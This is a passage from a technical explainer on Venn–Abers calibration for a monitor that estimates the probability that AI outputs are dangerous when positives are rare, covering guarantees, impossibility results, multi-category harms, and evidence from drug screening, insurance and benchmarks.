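In the four-output example, the lower values average about 0.21 and the upper values about 0.79, on either side of the actual share of 0.5. In the example with five positives, the lower and upper values average 0.39% and 1.39% over the 1,001 gaps.

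These two averages look much like the Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data, 0.16% to 1.16%, but they have no confidence level. The expectations in the formula average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn, as well as all new outputs. For the predictor that ignores the scores, the expected values at a true rate of 0.5% are 5/1,001 and 6/1,001, which bracket the rate. The values from a single calibration set bracket it only 18% of the time.

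Bracketing the base rate is also easy. Vovk and Petej point out that assigning the same probability, k/n, to every output already gives the right average. It is difficult to give different outputs different probabilities without losing validity.

### The calibration set in hand

The same averaging limits the main theorem. A method is marginally calibrated if its probabilities are right on average over new outputs and calibration sets together. It is conditionally calibrated if they are right for new outputs given the team's actual calibration set. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* draws this distinction and proves only marginal calibration for finite samples.

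Most teams would calibrate once and then use the result to score millions of outputs. If the calibration set contains too many positives by chance, the estimates for all of those outputs are shifted in the same direction. At a true rate of 0.5%, about 7% of samples of 1,000 contain nine or more positives. A team with such a sample, using the predictor that ignores the scores, would overstate the danger of every output by at least 0.4 percentage points until it recalibrated. Other possible samples would have erred in the other direction, but that wouldn't correct this team's estimates.

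The same paper proves that, given independent draws and some smoothness conditions, each of the two isotonic fits behind a Venn–Abers pair becomes conditionally calibrated in the limit as the calibration set grows. With n calibration labels, the squared calibration error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3), so the error itself shrinks like n^(−1/3). A team therefore needs 1,000 times as many labels to make the error ten times smaller. The result doesn't specify the constant in front of the rate, so it gives no error figure for 1,000 labels.

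Simpler methods have numerical bounds on their calibration error. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a monitor that sorts outputs into K bins fixed in advance and assigns each output a probability equal to the share of positives in its bin. They prove that the expected calibration error, averaged over calibration sets of n labels, is at most √(K/2n) for any distribution. With ten bins and 1,000 labels, the bound is about 7 percentage points, or 14 times a base rate of 0.5%. Reducing it to a tenth of the base rate would take 20 million labels. The bound is this large because it must hold for every distribution, including those in which half the outputs are dangerous. When positives are rare, the actual error would usually be far smaller, because the share of positives in a bin varies much less from sample to sample.

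### Only Venn predictors have this guarantee

Vovk and Petej prove that no method can offer the same guarantee with fewer or closer values, as long as the method doesn't depend on the order of the calibration outputs. Suppose a method gives a set of probabilities for each new output, and some rule selects one of them so that the selected probability is perfectly calibrated under every distribution. The rule may use the true label, but it too must not depend on the order of the calibration outputs. The set must then contain both values of some Venn predictor, though it may also contain other probabilities.

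The proof reverses the shuffling argument. It starts with any collection of 1,001 outputs and assigns each one the value that the rule would select if that output were the new one. For the selected value to be calibrated under every distribution, a fraction p of the outputs assigned the value p must be positive. Grouping the outputs by value therefore produces groups of exactly the kind a Venn predictor uses.

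This also shows why a single probability can't have the guarantee: p0 and p1 can differ. If the calibration set contains no positives, p0 is 0 for every Venn predictor, but p1 is above 0 because the new output counts as a positive in its group when its trial label is 1.

The condition about order is necessary. Vovk and Petej give a counterexample that amounts to discarding the first calibration output and applying the predictor that ignores the scores to the rest. The resulting predictor's selected value is perfectly calibrated, but its answer can depend on which output came first, so it doesn't contain the two values of any Venn predictor. This doesn't help the team, because it only wastes a label. The team has to choose how to group the outputs, and Venn–Abers prediction does this with isotonic regression.

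### What no method can guarantee

The theorem guarantees less than most users would like, but several impossibility results show that much stronger guarantees require assumptions about the data.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas published one such result in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020). Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel, in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), summarise it as showing that no method can guarantee exactly calibrated single probabilities for new cases without knowing the distribution. Even giving every output the base rate, which is the least informative calibrated prediction, requires knowing that rate exactly. Gupta and colleagues also proved that approximate calibration is possible only if the predictor divides cases into a finite or countable number of groups. Binning does this, and they used it to build confidence intervals for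 the probability in each group.

A more ambitious aim is an interval for the true probability of each individual output. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Rina Foygel Barber, 2020) addresses this question, and Angelopoulos, Barber and colleagues prove a closely related theorem in their textbook. Suppose a method's interval contains the true probability at least 95% of the time under every possible distribution. Then, whenever no exact output has a positive probability of recurring, the interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. The interval therefore can't be much narrower than one that has to cover the outcome, although an interval for a probability normally would be.

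The proof uses a second stream that the team couldn't tell apart from the real one. This stream picks outputs at random from a list of a billion outputs drawn from the real stream, each with its label fixed. If the team sees 1,001 outputs from the list, the chance that any output appears twice is about 0.05%, so the data look just like data from the real stream. But because the labels are fixed, each output's true probability in the second stream is 0 or 1, and an interval that covers it must also cover the label. Since the method can't distinguish the two streams, its intervals have to cover the label about as often on the real one.

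Any output could recur because text is discrete, but long outputs hardly ever do. A team would need many labels for each distinct output to avoid the problem.

When dangerous outputs are rare, the theorem guarantees less for them than for harmless ones. With a base rate of 0.5% and coverage of 95%, the interval must include 0 for at least 94.5% of outputs. It doesn't have to include 1 for any output, because missing every dangerous one lowers coverage by only 0.5 points. If the team requires 99.9% coverage, the interval may miss the label for at most 0.1% of all outputs, so it must include 1 for at least 80% of the dangerous outputs and still include 0 for nearly all the harmless ones. Where dangerous and harmless outputs look alike, most intervals would have to run from 0 to 1.

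Scores that can take any value between 0 and 1 cause a similar problem for tests of calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if an upper confidence bound on the calibration error of such scores is valid for every distribution, it usually can't be below the average distance between score and label. If the scores are all close to 0.5% and the base rate is 0.5%, that distance is about 1%. The team therefore usually couldn't certify an error below about twice the base rate, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

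They also prove that recalibration can't guarantee a low error if, like Platt scaling, it always maps different scores to different probabilities. The lowest error it could guarantee depends on how unpredictable the label is given the output. At a base rate of 0.5%, this limit is at most about 0.5%, which is small but could be as large as the base rate. Binning avoids the limit by giving many outputs the same probability, but loses some of the information in the scores.

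### Intervals with a stated error level

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel accept these limits and build what they call calibrated confidence intervals. An interval of this kind contains a calibrated prediction with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their method works for any numerical label, but for a monitor with labels 0 and 1 it goes as follows:

1. Train the scorer and set aside a calibration set, as for Venn–Abers prediction.
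2. Choose an error level, such as 5%.
3. For the new output, find a set of labels that contains the true label with a probability of at least 95%. Conformal prediction can supply this set.
4. Fit isotonic regression once for each label in the set, with the new output carrying that label.
5. Report the fitted values at the new output.

Under their theorem, if the calibration outputs and the new one are exchangeable, the value fitted with the true label is calibrated, and the reported values include it with a probability of at least 95%. The first claim extends the shuffling argument to numerical labels. The second holds because the method fits the true label whenever the set from step 3 contains it. If the error level is zero, the set must contain both labels, and the result is the ordinary Venn–Abers pair.

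When numerical labels have no upper or lower limits, the method needs a positive error level. Otherwise it would have to try arbitrarily large labels, and the interval would be infinitely wide. A monitor has only two possible labels, so the error level can change the interval in only a few ways. If the set contains both labels, the team gets the full Venn–Abers interval. If it contains one, the interval shrinks to a single value, either p0 or p1. If the set is empty, the interval is empty too.

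At a low base rate, an error level of 5% is almost meaningless, because a set that always contains only the label 0 meets it. The monitor would then always report p0, which is exactly 0 for an output just below rank 500. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel show that the interval misses the calibrated value exactly when the set misses the true label, so the interval would be wrong for every dangerous output and no others. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel had a similar problem with insurance policies, few of which lead to a claim.

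A natural fix is to require 95% coverage for dangerous and harmless outputs separately. The theorem allows this, because any such condition on the label set carries over to the interval. But the team has only five dangerous examples. A new dangerous output has a 1/6 chance of scoring below all five, so even a score that low doesn't let the team rule out the label 1 at the 5% level. The team would need at least 19 dangerous examples before it could rule out that label for any output.

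The label 0 is easier to rule out because the team has 995 negatives. If the conformal method uses the monitor's score to measure how unusual an output is, it rules out the label 0 for new outputs that score above about rank 54. These outputs would get p1 alone. Just below rank 4, for example, the monitor would report 75% instead of the range from 14% to 75%. The single number looks more precise, but if the output is harmless, it leaves out the calibrated value, 14%. The method is allowed to be wrong about 5% of harmless outputs, and these errors all occur near the top of the ranking, where the blocking decisions are hardest.

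The full pair avoids these errors but gives a wider interval. In a method with fixed bins, the interval's width is one divided by the number of outputs in the bin, including the new one. For isotonic regression, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that the average width tends to zero as the calibration set grows, provided that the number of blocks grows only slightly faster than the cube root of n. We can conclude little about small samples from this result. In the example with 1,000 labels, the average width over the 1,001 gaps is about 1.0 percentage point, twice the observed base rate.

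Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel also discuss how to pick a single number from the interval. A formula that van der Laan and Alaa proposed in 2024 starts from the midpoint m and moves it towards the observed base rate b:

p = m + (p1 − p0)(b − m).

Vovk and Petej's older formula, for squared loss, has the same form but uses 1/2 in place of b. The two formulas differ greatly when positives are rare. Just below rank 4, the newer formula gives 18% and the older one gives 48%. Over the 1,001 gaps, the newer formula's probabilities add up to about 7.2 expected dangerous outputs and the older one's to about 12, while the calibration set contains five. But Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel object that the newer formula can give a probability outside the interval. In the example, it gives 48% for an output above rank 1, whose interval starts at 60%.

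They prefer the plain isotonic fit computed without the new output. If that number lies outside the interval, they move it to the nearest end. They prove that the result approaches the true probability in large samples if the scorer ranks cases almost correctly and some other conditions hold. They describe their arguments for finite samples as largely heuristic. In the example, their method gives a probability of 0 to every output well below rank 50, as plain isotonic regression does.

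## A monitor with ten categories of harm

So far the monitor only estimates whether an output is dangerous. Many teams would also want to know what kind of danger it poses, because a nerve-gas recipe and a phishing email should go to different reviewers. Suppose the team now labels 10,000 outputs for ten categories of harm and finds 50 dangerous ones. One category has 30 of them, the next three have eight, four and two, and the other six have one each. No output in this sample falls into two categories, though a future one might.

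### Exclusive classes and overlapping labels

Classes are exclusive if every output belongs to exactly one of them. With K exclusive classes, a Venn predictor tries each class as the new output's label and records the shares of all the classes in its group, which gives K distributions. Suppose the new output falls into a group with 99 labelled outputs, of which 96 are safe, two concern weapons and one is fraud:

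| Trial label | Safe | Weapons | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Weapons | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Fraud | 96% | 2% | 2% |

As with two labels, the row for the true class is calibrated, but Gupta and colleagues note that we cannot know which row that is. Ten harms and "safe" would give eleven rows.

If categories can occur together, as when an output is both fraud and malware, ten yes-or-no labels can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. A Venn predictor for these combinations would have to try all 1,024 and return a distribution for each, although the calibration set contains only eleven of them. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty. Classifiers usually compute the probability of a whole label set by multiplying the probabilities for its labels, and with many labels the product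 becomes so small that its calibration is very hard to check.

The practical choice is to use a separate yes-or-no predictor, with its own scores, for each category. Each category then has its own pair of values and its own guarantee.

### Combining yes-or-no predictors

Mutually exclusive classes usually need yes-or-no predictors too, because isotonic regression requires scores ranked from least to most dangerous. A team can build these predictors in two ways.

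The one-against-rest construction uses one predictor per class, with all other classes as the negatives. In *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2026) used it to predict how many days early or late a parcel would arrive. They merged the Venn–Abers pair for each possible day into one probability, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one.

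The pairwise construction uses one predictor for every two classes. Manokhin (2017), in *Multi-class probabilistic classification using inductive and cross Venn–Abers predictors*, took this approach. Let r_ij be the probability of class i given that the output belongs to either i or j. If these probabilities were exact, the probability of class i would be

p_i = 1 / (Σ 1/r_ij − (K − 2)),

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 classes. This follows from 1/r_ij = 1 + p_j/p_i. Estimated values rarely agree with one another exactly, so these results also need rescaling.

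Eleven classes require 55 pairwise predictors, and each can use only the calibration outputs from its two classes. For 15 of the 55, both classes are harms with one example each, so the calibration set has only two outputs. Even if the scorer ranks those two correctly, every interval is at least 0.5 wide.

Before merging, each one-against-rest pair keeps the full guarantee for its own class. A pairwise predictor's guarantee applies only to outputs that belong to one of its two classes, and the monitor doesn't know in advance which outputs those are. Neither guarantee holds for the final distribution, because merging removes it and rescaling then changes each class's probability by an amount that depends on the other classes.

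Rescaling probabilities to sum to 100% is wrong when labels overlap. An output with a 90% chance of being fraud and an 80% chance of being malware would end up with 53% and 47%.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Manokhin reported that his predictors were more accurate than both uncalibrated ones and existing calibration methods. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested one-against-rest Venn–Abers calibration on 520 combinations of model and tabular dataset, and ranked it below no calibration. It also compared the best one-against-rest method, which fits smooth curves, with the best method designed for many classes. The one-against-rest method did slightly better on datasets with three classes, but worse once the comparison included datasets with four to six. *CalArena* didn't test language models. The two studies used different constructions and models, so their results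 don't directly contradict each other.

In *Calibrating Multi-Class Models*, Johansson, Löfström and Boström (2021) avoid the combination step, which they say has no obvious solution, by calibrating only the probability that the model's predicted class is correct. A monitor nearly always predicts "safe", so this amounts to estimating the probability of any harm, without identifying the category.

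### Fifty positives across ten categories

The total of 50 positives hides how little the team knows about most categories:

| Positives in the category | Number of categories | 95% interval for its base rate, upper end divided by lower end | Highest possible lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | about 2 | 30/31 = 0.97 |
| 8 | 1 | about 5 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | about 9 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | about 30 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
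| 1 | 6 | about 220 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

A category's only positive might rank third by that category's score. If a new output scores above all 10,000, its upper value is 1, as in the earlier example. With trial label 0, the new output and the two ranked just below it are negatives, and the positive comes next. Pooling these four outputs gives a lower value of 1/4, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 1.

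The lower value depends entirely on that one positive. It would be 0.5 if the positive ranked first and 0.05 if it ranked 20th.

The lower value is always 0 further down the ranking. A new output just below rank 3 gets an interval of 0 to 0.5, and one just below rank 5,000 gets 0 to 1/4,998. If the team blocks an output only when both values exceed 0.5, it can never block an output for any of the six harms that have a single example.

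### The probability of any harm

A team deciding whether to release an output needs the probability that it is harmful in any way, and calibration in each category doesn't provide this. Suppose each of ten categories has a base rate of 1%, and the monitor predicts 1% in every category for every output. These predictions are calibrated however the harms overlap, but the share of outputs that are harmful is 1% if the harms always occur together, about 9.6% if they are independent, and 10% if no two ever occur together.

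For exact probabilities, the chance of any harm is at least the largest category probability and at most the sum of all ten. The corresponding limits for Venn–Abers pairs would be the largest lower value and the sum of the upper values. The sum works on average, because each category's upper values average at least its base rate, so their sum averages at least the share of harmful outputs. But this limit is loose, because each predictor adds its own imaginary positive. Suppose the calibration set has 50 harmful outputs and all the scorers rank perfectly. Over the 10,001 gaps in each ranking, the ten sets of upper values add up to about 148, compared with about 60 for a single "any harm" predictor.

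The difference is larger for most of the traffic. An output in the middle of all ten rankings has an upper value of about 0.02% in each category, or 0.2% in total, while the single predictor would give it about 0.02%. Rescaling to exclusive classes would hardly change the total, because "safe" already has nearly all the probability.

The largest lower value is even less reliable. A category's lower values average no more than its base rate, but picking the largest of ten for each output tends to select values that are too high by chance. Six categories have only one example each, so these errors can be large. Neither limit is guaranteed for an individual output, because even a single category's interval can miss the true probability.

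A better solution is to label each output by whether it contains any harm and calibrate a predictor for that label directly. Its score could be the largest of the ten category scores, as long as the team chooses this rule without looking at the calibration labels. The resulting probability pair has the ordinary guarantee and uses all 50 positives.

Vovk and colleagues note that isotonic regression also works when only some cases can be ordered, and that the guarantee still holds. A monitor could therefore keep all ten scores and rank one output above another only if it scored at least as high in every category. They don't develop the idea, and ten scores seem too many for it. If the scores were independent, only about one pair of outputs in 512 could be ordered. An output that can't be ordered against any other forms its own group and gets an interval from 0 to 1. Real category scores are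 probably correlated, which would allow more pairs to be ordered.

### Sharing positives between sparse categories

The simplest way to share positives is to merge categories. If the team combines the six harms that have one example each into "other harms", the new category has six positives and its lower value can reach 6/7. The guarantee then applies to the merged label, so the monitor can no longer give a calibrated probability for any one of the six. The team should use the training data to decide which categories to merge. If it merges categories because they are rare in the calibration set, the shuffling argument no longer applies exactly.

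Another option keeps the categories separate but gives them a common scale. The team treats every combination of an output and a category as one case, which makes 100,000 cases with 50 positives, and fits one curve from score to probability. The estimates for a rare category then also draw on the 30 positives from the common one. This works only if a given score corresponds to about the same probability of harm in every category. Suppose outputs with a certain score are harmful 5% of the time in one category and 55% in another, and both categories are equally common at that score. The shared curve gives 30%, which is correct on average but off by 25 percentage points in each category. Henning and colleagues warn about this problem in evaluations that pool all labels, where overconfidence on one label can hide underconfidence on another.

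Researchers have developed clustering as a compromise for conformal prediction sets. The method in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups classes with similar score distributions and calibrates each group together. Its guarantee holds for the group, and for each class only if the scores of all classes in the group are exchangeable. Classes left out of the groups get a threshold based on all classes. A harm with one example would presumably be left out, since a single score isn't enough to tell which other harms it resembles. The method in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) clusters similar cases instead of classes, and it often improved coverage for individual classes on image and text benchmarks.

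A team could also settle for a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a method for building prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage across classes, counting each class equally so that the common harm doesn't dominate. But an average of 95% over ten harms can mean 100% coverage for nine of them and 50% for the tenth.

### Calibration within languages and user types

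A monitor can be calibrated overall and still overstate danger in English but understate it in Spanish. The direct remedy is to fit a separate Venn–Abers predictor for each language, which has the full guarantee within that language. However, this divides the positives by language as well as by category. Ten categories in five languages make 50 calibration sets, and since the team has only one, two or four positives in most categories, at least 28 of the sets would contain none.

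Van der Laan and Alaa propose a less demanding method, Venn multicalibration, in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*. The team first chooses the groups, which may overlap. For each trial label, it adds the new output to the calibration set and fits a correction to the scorer's probabilities so that they are right on average in every group. Let f* be the prediction obtained with the true label. For squared loss, their result is

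E[g(X)(Y − f*(X))] = 0

for every function g in the chosen class. If g is 1 for Spanish outputs and 0 for others, this means that f* has the same average over Spanish outputs as the label.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,999 Spanish outputs, two of them dangerous, and the scorer's probabilities average 0.40% over these and the new output. With trial label 0, the share of dangerous outputs is 2/2,000, or 0.10%, so the method subtracts 0.30 percentage points from every Spanish output's probability. With trial label 1, the share is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so the method subtracts 0.25 points. If the scorer gave the new output a probability of 2%, the two adjusted probabilities are 1.70% and 1.75%.

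This narrow pair has a much weaker guarantee than a Venn–Abers pair. It is right on average over Spanish outputs, but the Spanish outputs given 1.7% need not be dangerous 1.7% of the time. Like the ordinary guarantee, this one also averages over calibration sets, and two positives are weak evidence about Spanish outputs. Because dangerous outputs are rare, an output that the scorer put at 0.1% would also get a negative probability. A correction to the log-odds, fitted with log loss, would avoid this, and the general theorem seems to allow it.

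With overlapping groups, the team needs only eight group averages to be right for five languages and three user types, whereas separate predictors for every combination would need 15 calibration sets. But the guarantee doesn't cover a combination such as Spanish-speaking business users unless the team adds it as a group.

Asking for more corrections still widens the set of predictions. Van der Laan and Alaa tested the method on six tabular datasets with numerical outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. The average width was 0.0086 on a dataset with 4,354 cases and 18 features, but 0.665 on one with 797 cases and 101 features. On the second dataset, an ordinary correction without trial labels raised the calibration error from 0.0099 to 0.0209. The prediction made with the true label had an error of 0.0055, but no user could have identified that prediction in advance.

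### Tests on multi-label text

*Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) applied the two-label method to language models, but a literature search found no test of Venn predictors on multi-label text since 2025. In the closest recent work, Henning and colleagues compared other methods on news articles with 103 possible topics and medical notes with 8,930 possible codes.

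Henning and colleagues found that the usual ways of measuring calibration fail for rare labels. If every bin has the same number of predictions, nearly all bins contain probabilities close to 0, and a rare label looks well calibrated even if its few positive predictions are not. If the bins have equal widths, most are almost empty. On the news data, 73% of the non-empty bins held ten predictions or fewer. They therefore bin predictions above and below 50% separately and give each bin equal weight. They allow a different split when safety determines the threshold, so a monitor that sends outputs to review at 0.5% could split the bins there.

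By this measure, a standard classifier's probabilities for rare news topics were off by 8.3 percentage points on average. Focal loss, a training method that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right, reduced the error to 6.3. Giving positives more weight in proportion to class frequency raised it to 20.4. This matters for monitors because developers often correct for rarity in similar ways. Classifiers built on large language models had larger calibration errors than the best fine-tuned ones, even with retrieved examples in the prompt.

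"Rare" here means fewer than 100 training examples, but the rare topics averaged about 1,600 test examples each. A team with one example of a harm couldn't measure its monitor's calibration this way.

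## Drug screening, insurance claims and benchmark data

Drug discovery poses much the same problem as monitoring. A laboratory has a library of chemical compounds and wants to find the positives, the few that act on a particular biological target. Each test costs money, so a model trained on earlier tests scores the remaining compounds, and the chemists test those with the highest scores.

### Two compound screens

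Toccaceli, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *ExCAPE WP1. Probabilistic prediction*, applied inductive Venn–Abers prediction to two collections of tested compounds. They worked at Royal Holloway, University of London, and the drug company AstraZeneca, and wrote the memo for ExCAPE, a research project on predicting the activity of compounds. Their scorer was a support vector machine. The memo gives a merged probability, using the log-loss formula, for each of the 20 highest-ranked compounds in a test set of 10,000. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of active compounds to expect among the 20:

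| | Screen 827 | Screen 3717 |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 138,287 | 215,129 |
| Active compounds | 1,658 (1.20%) | 2,077 (0.97%) |
| Expected actives in the top 20 | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Observed actives in the top 20 | 12 | 20 |

The agreement is good, but 20 compounds are a weak test. If the probabilities for screen 827 were exactly right and the compounds independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so any count from 9 to 17 would have been unsurprising. The results within the list also give some reason for doubt, because the compounds ranked second to fourth each had a probability of about 70% and none was active, while the next six all were.

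The calibration set for screen 827 had 28,000 compounds. If these were drawn at random, about 336 would be active, compared with five positives in the monitor's calibration set. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a team would have to label about 3.4 million random outputs to find 336 positives.

The memo plots the two values without tabulating the widths. In screen 827 the gap between them grows at the highest scores, which Toccaceli and colleagues read as uncertainty about the probability there. The merged numbers also limit how wide the intervals can be. Rearranging the log-loss formula gives

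p1 − p0 = p1/p − 1,

and since p1 can't exceed 1, the width is at most 1/p − 1. In screen 3717, the top 20 compounds have merged probabilities between 0.992 and 0.994, so none of their intervals is wider than 0.8 percentage points. In screen 827, the merged probabilities fall from 0.80 to 0.61, which allows widths of up to 25 points at the top and 64 points at rank 20.

A monitor calibrated on few positives couldn't produce the narrow intervals of screen 3717, however good its scorer. With k positives in the calibration set, the merged probability can't exceed (k + 1)/(k + 2), so reaching 0.994 takes about 150 positives. With five positives, the maximum is 6/7, or about 86%.

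### Predicting the number of hits

Chemists often screen compounds in rounds, testing a batch, retraining a model on the results and using it to choose the next batch. Before each round, they want to know how many active compounds, or hits, the batch will contain. *Venn-Abers predictors for improved compound iterative screening in drug discovery* (2018) used the method to decide how many compounds to test to get a desired number of hits. Buendia, Kogej and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Hit Estimation for Iterative Screening Using Venn-ABERS Predictors*, presented a method for estimating the hits in any given round, so that a laboratory can decide when further rounds are no longer worthwhile. They describe the estimates as accurate.

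A monitoring team could plan its reviews in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the outputs in the queue. If ten new outputs fell in the first ten gaps of the ranking in the five-positive example, one in each gap, their lower probabilities would add up to 3.0 and their upper probabilities to 5.9. The team would then expect to find between three and six dangerous outputs.

Testing compounds in rounds can undermine such estimates, because chemists choose the compounds with the most promising predictions rather than a random sample of the library. If the tested compounds were also used for calibration, they wouldn't be exchangeable with the untested ones, just as a monitor's flagged outputs aren't exchangeable with its whole stream of outputs.

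### Insurance claims

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel tested their calibrated confidence intervals on 678,013 French motor liability policies. The label was the number of claims on a policy, from 0 to 4, and more than 95% of the policies had none. They trained three models on 60% of the data and used 20% (about 135,600 policies) for calibration and 20% for testing.

With an allowed error of 5%, every interval was either empty or a single number, so the intervals gave no information about uncertainty. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel compare this to allowing an error of 50% when two classes are equally common. With an allowed error of 1% or zero, the intervals were very narrow for most policies, whose predicted number of claims was below 0.4. They widened sharply at higher predictions, where there were few policies, and in any isotonic block with few members. None of the three models gave the narrowest intervals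 everywhere.

For the simplest model, a Poisson regression, the lower ends of the intervals averaged 7.30 predicted claims per 100 policy-years and the upper ends 7.58 when no error was allowed. Allowing an error of 1% left the lower average unchanged and reduced the upper one to 7.36, which cut the average width by nearly four-fifths. The errors probably fall mainly on the policies with the most claims, which are the most important cases in insurance as in monitoring, because a smaller label set is most likely to leave out high counts.

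The actual frequency in the test set was 7.50, inside the wider average range but outside the narrower one. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel don't find the miss surprising, because their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and this was only one. The claim frequency in the calibration set was 7.28, about 3% lower than in the test set, although the split was random. That chance difference is more than three times the average width of the narrower intervals.

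Petej and Vovk developed their regressors for numerical labels at the same time as Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel were developing their own intervals. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel describe the intervals from these regressors as a special case of theirs.

### General benchmarks

Manokhin and Grønhaug ran the broadest comparison, testing 21 classifiers on 30 two-class datasets. Five-fold cross-validation gave them 150 test folds per classifier. Venn–Abers calibration lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.8% for Platt scaling. Plain isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, using three parameters instead of two. It helped in 67.1% of cases, compared with 63.2% for Venn–Abers, but Venn–Abers produced fewer very bad results.

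Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, reanalysed the same results, so this paper isn't independent evidence. He sorted the classifiers by how well they rank cases and how well calibrated they are before correction. He expected Venn–Abers calibration to help most with classifiers that rank well but give poor probabilities. One of these is XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. Its log loss fell by 12.6% on average and improved in 84.7% of folds.

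Beta calibration did as well or better on all five classifiers in this group:

| Classifier | Venn–Abers: change in log loss | Folds improved | Beta: change in log loss | Folds improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −10.8% | 84.7% | −11.2% | 87.3% |
| TabM | −20.8% | 81.3% | −20.8% | 85.3% |
| LightGBM | −6.3% | 63.3% | −7.0% | 67.3% |
| Histogram Gradient Boosting | −5.2% | 57.3% | −5.9% | 61.3% |
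| ModernNCA | −4.4% | 59.3% | −4.8% | 64.0% |

These figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper, which gives XGBoost's improvement as 10.8% instead of 12.6% without explaining the difference. The two methods always differ by less than one percentage point. On this evidence, Venn–Abers is no more accurate than beta calibration, so the reasons to prefer it are its guarantee and the pair of values it produces.

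Calibration made some of the best classifiers worse. CatBoost, another program that combines decision trees, had the second-best average rank for log loss before calibration. Venn–Abers raised its log loss by 2.1% on average and improved it in only 24% of folds. Two other strong classifiers, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine, also ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. Manokhin attributes this to the noise a calibrator adds when there is little left to correct. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that another possible cause is having fewer cases for training after setting aside a calibration set, and their design can't separate the two effects. Losing training data would probably hurt a monitor more, because its positives are so scarce.

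Venn–Abers calibration also lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 0.6% to 0.7% for XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Calibration can lower it by creating ties, because a positive that used to outscore a negative in the same isotonic block now only equals it. In screen 827, nine of the top 20 compounds shared a merged probability of 0.611. Manokhin's proof that a calibrator can't change AUC if it never reverses the order of two scores doesn't cover such ties. A monitor can avoid the loss by using the original score to order its review queue and the calibrated values only as probabilities.

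Neither paper reports the base rates of the 30 datasets, so we can't tell whether any had fewer than 1% positives. The datasets range from about 500 to 50,000 cases. At a base rate of 1%, the smallest would have about five positives, or one per test fold. At 1 in 10,000, the largest would also have only about five. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests and say that their design may not suit small, heavily imbalanced datasets.

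### Why average scores hide the rare class

Log loss averages over every case, and when positives are rare, nearly every case is an easy negative. Toccaceli and colleagues saw the effect of this when they compared Venn–Abers prediction with Platt scaling on screen 827. The two methods gave clearly different probabilities for high-scoring compounds, but their median log loss over 20 runs was almost the same because about 95% of the test compounds had low scores, for which the methods agreed.

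Errors in the highest probabilities barely change the average log loss. If another method had given each of the top 20 compounds in screen 827 a probability of 80% instead of about 65%, it would have predicted 16 active compounds, when only 12 were active. If 80% were right, 12 or fewer would be active only about 3% of the time. But replacing 65% with 80% raises the average log loss over the 10,000 test compounds by only 0.0002, compared with a total of about 0.065 for a predictor that gives every compound the base rate.

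Toccaceli and colleagues also tried computing the loss only on active compounds, which made the difference between the methods visible. They note that this measure does not reward accurate probabilities. A predictor could get a perfect score by giving every compound a probability of 1 of being active, so a lower loss on the actives may only mean that a method gives higher probabilities.

Expected calibration error is no better. If the top 20 compounds form their own bin, the same change from 65% to 80% adds only 0.0003 to the error, because the bin holds 0.2% of the test set. Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked 21 classifiers on a related measure, the estimated calibration index, and the one with the best average rank always gives the base rate, regardless of the case.

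Manokhin relies on a different measure, Spiegelhalter's Z, which avoids bins. With p for the stated probability and y for the label, it is

Z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)).

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction suggests miscalibration. Ignoring the sign, Venn–Abers calibration cut XGBoost's average value from 8.70 to 1.26 and CatBoost's by about a third, even though CatBoost's log loss got worse.

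For rare positives, Z has the same weakness as the other measures. The factor 1 − 2p is close to 1 for nearly all cases, so Z mostly compares the total number of positives with the total predicted. Manokhin acknowledges that it mainly tests this overall match. The factor is zero at a probability of 50%, so a case there adds nothing to Z whatever its label, even though a team might well set its blocking threshold at that point. Above 50% the factor is negative, so overstated probabilities in that range can cancel overstated probabilities among the many low-probability cases.

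### Checking the top of the ranking

A more useful test compares the observed and expected numbers of dangerous outputs among those with the highest scores. The team chooses a score cutoff or a number of top-scoring outputs in advance. It adds up the lower probabilities of the new outputs selected this way, does the same for the upper probabilities, and then labels those outputs and counts the dangerous ones. If the count is further outside the range between the two sums than chance would plausibly explain, the probabilities are wrong where they affect decisions.

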